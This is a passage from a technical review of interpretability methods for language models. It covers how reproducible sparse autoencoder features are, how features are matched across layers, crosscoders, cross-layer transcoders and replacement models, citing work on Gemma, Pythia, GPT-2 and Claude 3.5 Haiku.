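In the harder setting, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to how unevenly features occur in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–60% of all activations, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data without finding the rest. This doesn't explain the results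 in the easier setting, where all features were equally common. There, the three failing designs must have found a different set of directions that rebuilds the vectors fairly well.

Artificial data can make SAEs look better or worse than they would on real data. The features in this test occurred independently, unlike those in real text, and the space was very crowded. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on data with related features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. On the same kind of data, Chanin's SAEs reached average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 between matched pairs, which is substantial but far from perfect. How much an SAE recovers evidently depends a lot on the data and the training settings.

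### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues needed a comparison that didn't depend on knowing the true features. They trained SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that features write are random and never change. Training adjusts only what activates each feature.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that features read are random and never change. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions that features write.
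- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions that features write start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If the standard tests detect whether an SAE has found meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three baselines. The headline results were close, with the baselines scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single one matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 features active on average.

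| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Label scores varied too. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has 64% of its squared length along the old direction, and training can point the other 36% in any new direction. Training can also freely change what activates each feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, leaving about 10% free, the variance explained fell to 0.69 and sparse probing to 0.64, while causal editing held up at 0.68. So the vectors' freedom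 to move explains some of the baseline's success, but a feature can evidently support an edit while writing in a mostly random direction.

Some of the rest is due to how the tests work. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, a few will track almost any concept by luck, which helps every SAE at sparse probing. The gap of 0.03 on that test is also smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found a single run needs to detect a difference. The causal editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.49, against 0.53 for the trained one, so this test reveals little about either.

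Korznikov and colleagues repeated each comparison with three random seeds. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds, a non-significant result doesn't show that the methods perform equally well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training an SAE achieves nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgement of SAEs. But it does show that good scores on these tests are not enough to conclude, as people often do, that a dictionary's directions are the ones the model uses.

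### Whether another training run finds the same feature

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts from. If an SAE uncovers a fixed set of features in the model, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using different seeds but the same text in the same order. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

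Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. In a comparison of nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

The feature for country names in Supreme Court citations had no real counterpart in the other dictionary. Its closest match there had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Yet the feature's own label scored 0.87, well above the average of 0.72. Shared features had better labels on average, but many unshared ones were also interpretable, so any single run misses features that a person would have found meaningful.

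Agreement between seeds rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement for small dictionaries of the ReLU type. TopK SAEs had recovered nearly every planted feature in the easier artificial test, but that success evidently doesn't carry over to real activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of what the model contains.

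In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted, for each feature, how many of the other runs contained a feature with a similar decoder direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the dictionary was smaller and the test less strict than Paulo and Belrose's. Many features reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to the surface of the text. Their automated labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

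The directions of unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. For example, one run might learn three features in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn three at 60, 180 and 300. The closest features from the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none counts as reproduced, even though both sets cover the same plane. If the model uses such a region as a whole, no single direction in it is the correct one, and a label for one feature describes a direction that the SAE happened to learn.

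Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. In this case, the new SAE was more stable and explained about as much variance as an ordinary one.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Most of the improvement in reconstruction came within the first 5 million tokens, by which point the rebuilt vectors preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference's did. Label scores showed no steady trend and were sometimes higher with less data.

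The features themselves took far more data to stabilise. Under Paulo and Belrose's criterion, 2% of the features in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28% to 47%. A looser criterion, which requires only that a feature's reading and writing directions give the same partner, matched 67% of BatchTopK features at 5 million tokens, but a feature and its partner can have little in common. For example, one feature for medical topics was paired with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

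Even the strict figures may make the method look better than it is. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less. Researchers who only need good reconstruction can apparently use much less data, but anyone making a claim about a particular feature should check that it reappears in another run.

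### Whether the model uses the feature

A reproducible feature with an accurate label may still not affect the model's behavior. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and claims near the top require an intervention.

Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's residual stream at one layer with their SAE's reconstruction, left out some of the features, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones (those that reappear across seeds), because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still worsened its predictions much more, so in this model stable features tend to matter more to the output.

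This is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide an unstable feature that matters a lot on a few unusual prompts. It also doesn't test whether the labels describe the effects. For the Supreme Court feature, a fair test would be to ablate it inside case citations, see which of Pythia's predictions change, and compare the result with ablating an equally active feature whose label is unrelated to law.

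## Following a feature from one layer to the next

To see how a model builds up an answer, researchers have to connect the features at different layers, and separately trained SAEs don't do this. If one SAE is trained on the residual stream after layer 13 and another after layer 14, feature 500 in one dictionary has no relation to feature 500 in the other. Even if both dictionaries contain a feature for panic, nothing in the training links the two. But each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of what is there after layer 13 should still be there after layer 14. Researchers have looked for this continuity by matching features after training and by training one dictionary on many layers at once.

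### Features that are active on the same tokens

The simplest way to match features is to see which ones are active together. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through the 12-layer GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 features per layer. They calculated the correlation between activations for about six billion pairs of features in adjacent layers. They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by reading the labels of many pairs and judging where the meanings stopped being equivalent.

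One feature for the word "panic" passes through at least five layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 from each layer to the next. Its automated labels range from "panic and anxiety" to "a sense of urgency or crisis", a variation that probably reflects the labelling more than the feature. In another case, the match revealed that GPT-3.5 had mislabelled a feature as concerning padding and cushioning, when it was active on the words "pad" and "pads".

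More than half of the features at each layer had no partner in the next one, and in later layers the share rose to about 80%. Such a feature may have disappeared from the residual stream, or the next SAE may have failed to learn it. To find out which, Balcells and colleagues checked whether the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE failed to reconstruct had a component along the missing feature's direction. They found no sign that it did, but this check only works if the feature keeps its direction between layers. Two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds can also leave many features unmatched, so some of the apparent turnover may come from the SAEs rather than GPT-2.

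Some features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 feature for Estonia resembled an AND gate because it was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for Estonian names and places. A layer-2 feature for "currently" resembled an OR gate because it was almost always active when either of two layer-1 features about current events was. Each test covers only half of what a gate requires. If the Estonia feature were active on 1,000 tokens, and both of its inputs were active on those tokens and on 4,000 others, it would pass the test perfectly, but a real AND gate would be active on all 5,000.

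Other features became more specialised. A layer-2 feature responded to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 responded only to evidence in court.

To check whether any of these links were causal, Balcells and colleagues set earlier features to zero and measured how much the later ones changed. The effect was larger on average for pairs with higher correlations, but the relationship was loose. They describe their graph as primarily correlational. Setting features to zero one at a time can also miss real causes, because when either of two earlier features is enough to activate a later one (an OR gate), the later feature stays active after one of them is removed.

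### Features that point the same way

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match features without running any text. They take the direction that a feature writes at the end of a layer and find its highest cosine similarity with any feature in each of three other dictionaries. These cover the residual stream before the layer, the layer's MLP output and its attention output. The scores suggest where the feature came from:

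| Similarity to previous stream | Similarity to MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Carried over and processed |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Laptev and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. One feature at layer 7 concerns measurements in particle physics. Its similarity is 0.30 to its best match in the previous stream, a feature for dark matter experiments, and 0.82 to its best match in the MLP output, a feature for datasets and classification. According to the table, the feature is new, but they classify it as processed, arguing that the MLP added the idea of measurement to an existing physics theme. The thresholds for "high" and "low" differ from layer to layer, which leaves room for judgement.

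Squaring the scores gives a rough idea of the proportions. If the two matched directions are perpendicular, the MLP feature accounts for 67% of the layer-7 feature's squared length and the dark matter feature for 9%, so the layer-7 feature looks more like a new feature than a processed one. A feature for gauge bosons at layer 17 is a better example of processing. Its scores are 0.48 for the previous stream and 0.79 for the MLP, which give 23% and 62% when squared.

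Repeating the matching from layer to layer produces a chain, which Laptev and colleagues call a flow graph. The graph that contains both of these features starts at layer 0 with a feature labelled as neglect or care in family relationships and ends in the Standard Model of particle physics. There is always a nearest feature, so the chain continues even where nothing relevant precedes it. When Laptev and colleagues used flow graphs to promote a topic, they cut them wherever the similarity to the previous stream fell below 0.5. That rule would break the physics graph at both layer 7 and layer 17.

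Feature directions change most in a model's earliest layers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found that 87% of the features in GPT-2's first dictionary had no match in the second with a similarity above 0.3, compared with 16% at the next step. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 83% and 52%, falling below 5% in later layers. Yet the "panic" feature, from the same GPT-2 SAEs, has a correlation of 0.97 between the first two dictionaries. Evidently a feature can stay active on the same tokens while the layer writes it in a new direction, in which case comparing directions will miss it.

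Where directions do match closely, the meanings usually match too. Cho and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the labels of matched GPT-2 features were. The closest matches scored 0.68 and the weakest 0.16. Most of the closest were features for a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Matt", so this is weaker evidence for matches between abstract features.

### Removing a predecessor and steering several layers

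If an earlier feature has a similar direction to a later one, it may be the later feature's predecessor. To test this, Laptev and colleagues took tokens where both features were active, subtracted the earlier one from the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output, ran the rest of the layer and checked whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched it off more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. When a feature had active predecessors in both the residual stream and the MLP output, they usually had to remove both to switch it off.

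These interventions are better evidence than similarity alone, but part of the result follows from how Laptev and colleagues chose the pairs. If two features point in nearly the same direction, subtracting one will lower the reading of the other unless the layer compensates. Many features also had no predecessor to remove. In their samples of web text, stories, mathematics and Python code, the most common case was a feature with none of its three matches active. A feature could also have different active predecessors on different tokens, so a single flow graph can't describe its origin on every token.

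They also used flow graphs for steering. To suppress talk of physics, they started with ten features, including ones for dark matter and quantum theory, and added related features from the flow graphs. Gemma then continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for physics content and coherence. Suppressing the larger set worked better than suppressing only the original ten and depended less on choosing the right strength. Small changes spread over many layers worked better than a large change at one layer. When they promoted topics such as weddings or religion, steering at several layers usually made the topic more prominent but sometimes made the text less coherent.

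The larger set might have worked better simply because it contained more features about physics. A comparison with the same number of physics features, chosen by their labels alone, would show how much the flow graph contributed.

Flow graphs may also help explain odd side effects of steering. Earlier researchers had found that strongly steering a "London" feature at layer 12 produced text about fashion and exhibitions. The flow graph for this feature passes through fashion-related features in earlier layers. But Laptev and colleagues already knew about the side effect when they built the graph, so a fairer test would be to predict a side effect before observing it.

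### One dictionary for all layers

Matching would be unnecessary if every layer used the same dictionary. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream after every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. A feature then has the same direction at every layer but can be active at some and inactive at others. They expected features to become active at some layer and stay active through the later ones.

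Over 10 million tokens, a typical feature was active at many layers, but on any single token it tended to be active at only one. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. The variance of its layer is 9 across both tokens but zero on each token. In the Pythia models, the variance on a single token was only about 1–10% of a feature's variance over all tokens.

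One possible reason is that a concept's direction changes between layers, so one fixed direction can't track it. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a learned transformation that translates each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. Features were then active at somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Another possible reason is that their SAE kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature could remain in the residual stream but drop off the list when later layers added stronger ones.

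### Crosscoders

A crosscoder shares features between layers without requiring them to keep the same direction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave each feature a separate reading and writing direction for every layer but only one activation per token. If x(1), x(2) and so on are the stream at successive layers, feature i has the activation

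fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ(1) · x(1) + eᵢ(2) · x(2) + … + cᵢ)

and the crosscoder rebuilds each layer l from the same activations:

x̂(l) = b(l) + f₁d₁(l) + f₂d₂(l) + …

Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σₗ ‖x(l) − x̂(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + …)

The penalty depends on how many layers a feature writes to. A feature with an activation of 1 and directions of length one at four layers adds a penalty of 4λ, the same as four such features in separate SAEs. Treating the four directions as one long vector would reduce the penalty to 2λ, which would favour features that span many layers. Lindsey and colleagues instead summed the lengths of the directions, which makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and makes it easier to learn features that belong to a single layer.

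One motivation for crosscoders was to remove duplicate features. If two concepts are present at five successive layers, and the model computes another from them at the third layer that remains through the fifth, separate SAEs need 13 features, most of them copies, while an ideal crosscoder needs three. Another motivation was that consecutive MLPs may each write part of the same feature, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on either MLP's output would see only part of the feature.

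The crosscoder above is acausal, because a feature's activation can depend on layers later than some of those it reconstructs. This is fine for cataloguing features, but in the model, layer 2 can't use information from layer 15. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature's activation is computed from one layer, and the feature reconstructs that layer and all later ones. In tests, this version needed a dictionary three to four times as large to perform as well as the acausal one. Strictly causal versions include the cross-layer transcoder, whose features predict the outputs of MLPs.

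On an 18-layer model, an acausal crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, so the layers evidently share much of their structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach a given loss. Most of its features wrote most strongly at one layer and faded on either side, sometimes abruptly but often gradually, and many had substantial writing directions at most or all layers. These directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the feature remained strong.

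Lindsey and colleagues found a likely cause of this drift when they trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Its features clustered into those present only before the MLP, those present only after it, and those shared by both. The shared features often pointed in quite different directions on the two sides, as if the MLP had passed them on in a new direction. This is a problem for classifying features by direction. The flow-graph method would classify a feature passed on in this way as new, because it would resemble the MLP output and not the previous stream.

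Researchers have since used the method to compare snapshots of a model during training, for instance in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). But a newer test casts doubt on how well crosscoder features combine information from several layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models. They blanked out one layer of the crosscoder's input at a time and measured how much each feature's activation changed. For each feature, they then divided the sum of the changes by the largest change. If blanking one layer changes the activation by 90%, another by 60% and the other six by 5% each, the score is 1.8 / 0.9 = 2, meaning the feature depends on roughly two layers.

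On Pythia 410M, the average score was about 2 out of 8, although the same calculation with the lengths of the writing directions gave more than 7. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. But the writing directions show where a feature helps to rebuild the stream, while the blanking test shows which layers the crosscoder needs to detect it. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so a crosscoder might detect a digit from one layer even if all eight represent it. The test also changes only the crosscoder's input, so it does not show which layers the language model uses.

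Their alternative builds each feature's directions from patterns shared across layers, and randomly hides 5% of the layer inputs during training so that features can't rely on a single layer. This roughly doubled the score. On Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini judged 3,319 of 16,384 features to represent a meaningful concept, compared with 405 for a standard crosscoder. But forcing features to depend on more layers made them worse at detecting known concepts. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 73, compared with 82 without hiding inputs. Each result comes from a single training run.

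### What a match leaves open

A panic feature at layer 13 may match one at layer 14 almost perfectly without activating it. Both may respond separately to the word "panic", whose embedding has been in the residual stream from the start. Distinguishing the two cases requires intervening on the layer-13 feature and checking whether the layer-14 feature changes.

A crosscoder has no such pair to test, because one activation represents the feature at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore link a feature read at layer 10 directly to one it depends on at layer 1, skipping the copies in between. They also warn that this causal account probably differs from what happens in the model. If layer 5 had removed the layer 1 feature and layer 6 had computed it again from other information, the direct link would hide both steps.

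Matching also misses causes that don't resemble their effects. For example, the "music companies" feature at "Music" may influence the "Apple" feature at "by". The two features differ in meaning and are active at different positions, so correlation on the same token and cosine similarity probably wouldn't connect them. Finding the link requires working out what the attention heads and MLPs do with the earlier feature.

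## Transcoders: replacing a layer's computation with readable features

An SAE takes in a vector and returns nearly the same vector. Researchers can train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output. They might find a feature for Polish surnames active in the input and a feature for citations active in the output, but neither SAE would show how the MLP computed the second from the first.

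In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain why this gap is hard to close. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1.5), where p is the strength of the Polish-surname feature and q is the strength of a feature for text in brackets. When p is 1 and q is 0, the neuron is off, and raising p slightly changes nothing. When both are 1, the neuron is on, and each extra unit of p adds one unit to its activation. The measured effect of p on the neuron is therefore 0 on one token and 1 on another, and a real MLP has thousands of such neurons. So measuring the effect on one prompt doesn't show whether Polish surnames always have it, or whether English surnames would have it too.

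### From an MLP's input to its output

A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of describing the activations on either side of it. It has the same encoder, decoder and L1 penalty as a basic SAE, but it reads the MLP's input x, and its decoder's output ŷ has to match the MLP's output y instead of x:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The result is itself an MLP, much wider than the original but with few units active on any token.

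Now take a feature s that writes along d_s and a feature t in a later layer's transcoder that reads along e_t, at the same token position. Leaving out rescaling steps, the direct contribution of s to t's reading is

f_s × (d_s · e_t)

Only f_s depends on the text, because the dot product of the two directions is fixed once training ends. If that product is 0.6, an f_s of 5 adds 3 to t's reading on any token, whatever other features are active. The transcoder still has a nonlinearity, but it applies to each feature separately, after the contributions to that feature are summed.

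If s and t are at different positions, an attention head has to carry the contribution. The head multiplies d_s by its own fixed matrix and then by an attention weight. That weight depends on the text, and a transcoder doesn't explain it. More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that the simple arithmetic holds inside the substitute, so its usefulness depends on how well the substitute approximates the MLP.

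The same arithmetic can show which tokens would activate a feature, without running any text through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the reading direction of a feature in GPT-2's first layer by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Polish and similar surnames.

They also tested whether such information was enough to work out what an unknown feature does. They picked features at random from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to interpret them without seeing any of the text that activated them. For one feature, the contributions on a hidden passage came from semicolon features at the current position, a feature for years such as 1973 one position back, a surname feature two positions back, and an opening-bracket feature further back. They guessed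 that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and the passage turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is better evidence than an explanation written after reading the examples, because the guess could easily have been wrong.

Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each from the same layer of Pythia 410M, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. They also substituted transcoders or SAEs into three small models. At the same L0, the transcoders damaged the models' predictions no more than the SAEs did, and often less. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate used for both on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

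Another experiment used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one late MLP with a transcoder and ablated all but a few of its features. Those few recovered most of GPT-2's performance, while the original MLP needed many more neurons to do as well. These features responded to years in a certain range and raised the logits of later years. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers included the 24th feature on their list, which raised the logits of all two-digit years about equally.

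Transcoder features also differ less from neurons than they appeared to in 2024. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many late-layer transcoder features closely match single neurons.

### Features that write to many layers

Tracing an answer through a whole model requires a substitute for every MLP. A separate transcoder can be trained for each layer, but the same concept then tends to reappear as a new feature in successive layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) instead used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

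Let x(l) be the residual stream that the features at layer l read, and a(l) the list of their activations. Then

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + W_dec(2→l) a(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

The rows of W_enc(l) are the features' reading directions. The columns of W_dec(k→l) are the directions that features from layer k write at layer l. The rebuilt output of the third MLP, for example, is the sum of what features from layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. Training minimises

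loss = Σₗ ‖y(l) − ŷ(l)‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ(l)‖ · aᵢ(l))

where dᵢ(l) is a single long vector made by joining all the writing directions of feature i at layer l, and c is a constant chosen before training.

The function tanh rises almost in proportion to small inputs and then levels off at 1. It is 0.46 at 0.5, 0.96 at 2 and 0.999 at 4. Once a feature is strongly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to this penalty, so the penalty causes much less shrinkage than an L1 penalty would.

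Joining the directions also makes the penalty smaller for one feature that writes to several layers than for several features that each write to one. Suppose c and all activations are 1. Four separate features that each write a direction of length one at a different layer add 0.76 each to the penalty, for a total of 3.05. A single feature that writes the same four directions has a joined length of 2 and adds only 0.96. The crosscoder penalty in the previous section would be the same in both cases, because it adds up the lengths. Training therefore pushes a CLT strongly toward using one early feature in place of several later ones, whether or not the original model works that way.

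The links between CLT features are still fixed products, except that the earlier feature may write at several layers before the later one reads, so the directions it writes have to be added first. If a feature at layer 3 writes directions at layers 3, 4 and 5 whose products with the reading direction of a feature at layer 6 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the link is their sum, again 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues call this link a virtual weight.

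Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) were trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, and on a small 18-layer research model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and reconstructed the MLP outputs with an error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. In both models, larger CLTs had lower errors, and their features scored better on automated tests of interpretability.

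### Running the model on features alone

A low error at each layer doesn't guarantee that the features can replace all the MLPs at once. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model that substitutes the CLT's reconstruction for every MLP output and computes attention as usual. During training, the CLT always reads activations from the original model, but in the replacement model each layer reads a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers, so small errors can build up.

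With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from a public text collection, but kept only those on which the original model predicted the correct next token with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Because the features alone did not reproduce the original's prediction on the other half of these prompts, researchers usually trace a prompt through a local replacement model, which adds the missing activity back in.

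Better reconstruction doesn't always make a model easier to trace. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025) presents replications by researchers from several organisations, who used a measure called the replacement score. This is the share of the prompt tokens' influence on the output that passes only through features, not through reconstruction errors. In one experiment on GPT-2, the researchers trained a set of transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions resemble the original's. The difference between the two sets of predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. In another, they gave each transcoder an extra linear path from its input to its output. This lowered the reconstruction error without raising the replacement score, probably because the extra path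 also passes on errors from earlier layers.

A transcoder that matches an MLP's outputs can also lose the geometry of its representations. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. A transcoder breaks this computation into "lookup table" features, each for a particular combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues describe the original geometry as "shattered". Each feature may be accurate for the sums it covers, but the collection doesn't reveal the model's general method for addition.

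Part of the remaining error depends on how training distributes active features over layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, using 32,768 features per layer. With ten features active at every layer, the unexplained variance exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19 but was below 4% in the last layer. They then set a single limit of 360 active features per token across all layers, so the number could vary by layer.

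| Rule for choosing active features | Average active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 |

Sharing the places across layers improved reconstruction in 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine. The average error fell only slightly, but the replacement score rose by 0.04 on 100 test prompts. JumpReLU's poor result is harder to interpret because 41% of its features were dead, and Zhuo and colleagues found it sensitive to the strength of the penalty. They also used a different penalty from the tanh one above. JumpReLU had given the best CLTs in the earlier GPT-2 replications, but it needed careful tuning, so TopK may just be easier to tune.

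### The Copenhagen chain

CLTs are attractive mainly because they shorten the path from prompt to output. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total. In the graphs for one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output, weighted by influence, had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. The replacement scores differed even more on another prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", at 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders.

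For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark", the extra steps come from a chain of Copenhagen features. One path through the per-layer transcoders has seven of these steps in a row, each activating the next. The CLT reduces them all to features at layer 1, which write directly to the later layers.

This repetition may keep "Copenhagen" readable to later layers. In many models, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and each layer rescales it to a standard size before reading it. If the vector doubles in length while its Copenhagen component stays the same, that component is half as large after rescaling, so later layers may need to keep writing "Copenhagen". If so, treating the repetitions as one feature leaves out little of interest. It also makes tracing more robust, since a single missing feature would break a seven-step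 chain.

But in the per-layer graph, unlike the CLT graph, some of the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. Suppose the original model does this too, with Copenhagen at layer 1 activating Denmark at layer 5, which then strengthens Copenhagen at layer 8. A CLT can produce the same MLP outputs if the layer-1 feature writes "Copenhagen" directly at layer 8. Both accounts may fit ordinary text equally well, but suppressing Denmark at layer 5 would weaken Copenhagen at layer 8 in the original model and leave it unchanged in the CLT.

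CLTs distribute their features in a way that is consistent with such shortcuts. In Zhuo and colleagues' model, layer 3 averaged 13.8 active features, even though its output is easy to rebuild, while the last layer averaged only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain that early features help rebuild the outputs of later layers because they can write to all of them with little extra penalty. This doesn't prove that the CLT skips real steps, since information from early layers does persist in the stream, but other work has found that CLTs can be unfaithful in this way.

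Per-layer transcoders keep more of the original sequence of steps, but their paths are longer and more fragile. The replications also suggest that they perform closer to CLTs than the Copenhagen example implies. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, even with the same number of parameters, but Lindsey and colleagues describe the per-layer results as "not dramatically worse".

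### Links that the model never uses

Virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, but they are an unreliable guide to how the whole model is wired, because every pair of features has one, including pairs that are never active together. Because millions of features share the stream, some of these weights are large by chance. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest links of a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model, many led to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, a substantial share of even the strongest positive links joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. A large virtual weight shows only what one feature would contribute to another if both were active.

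One remedy is to weight each link by how the two features behave on real text:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average of (a_s × a_t) / average of a_t

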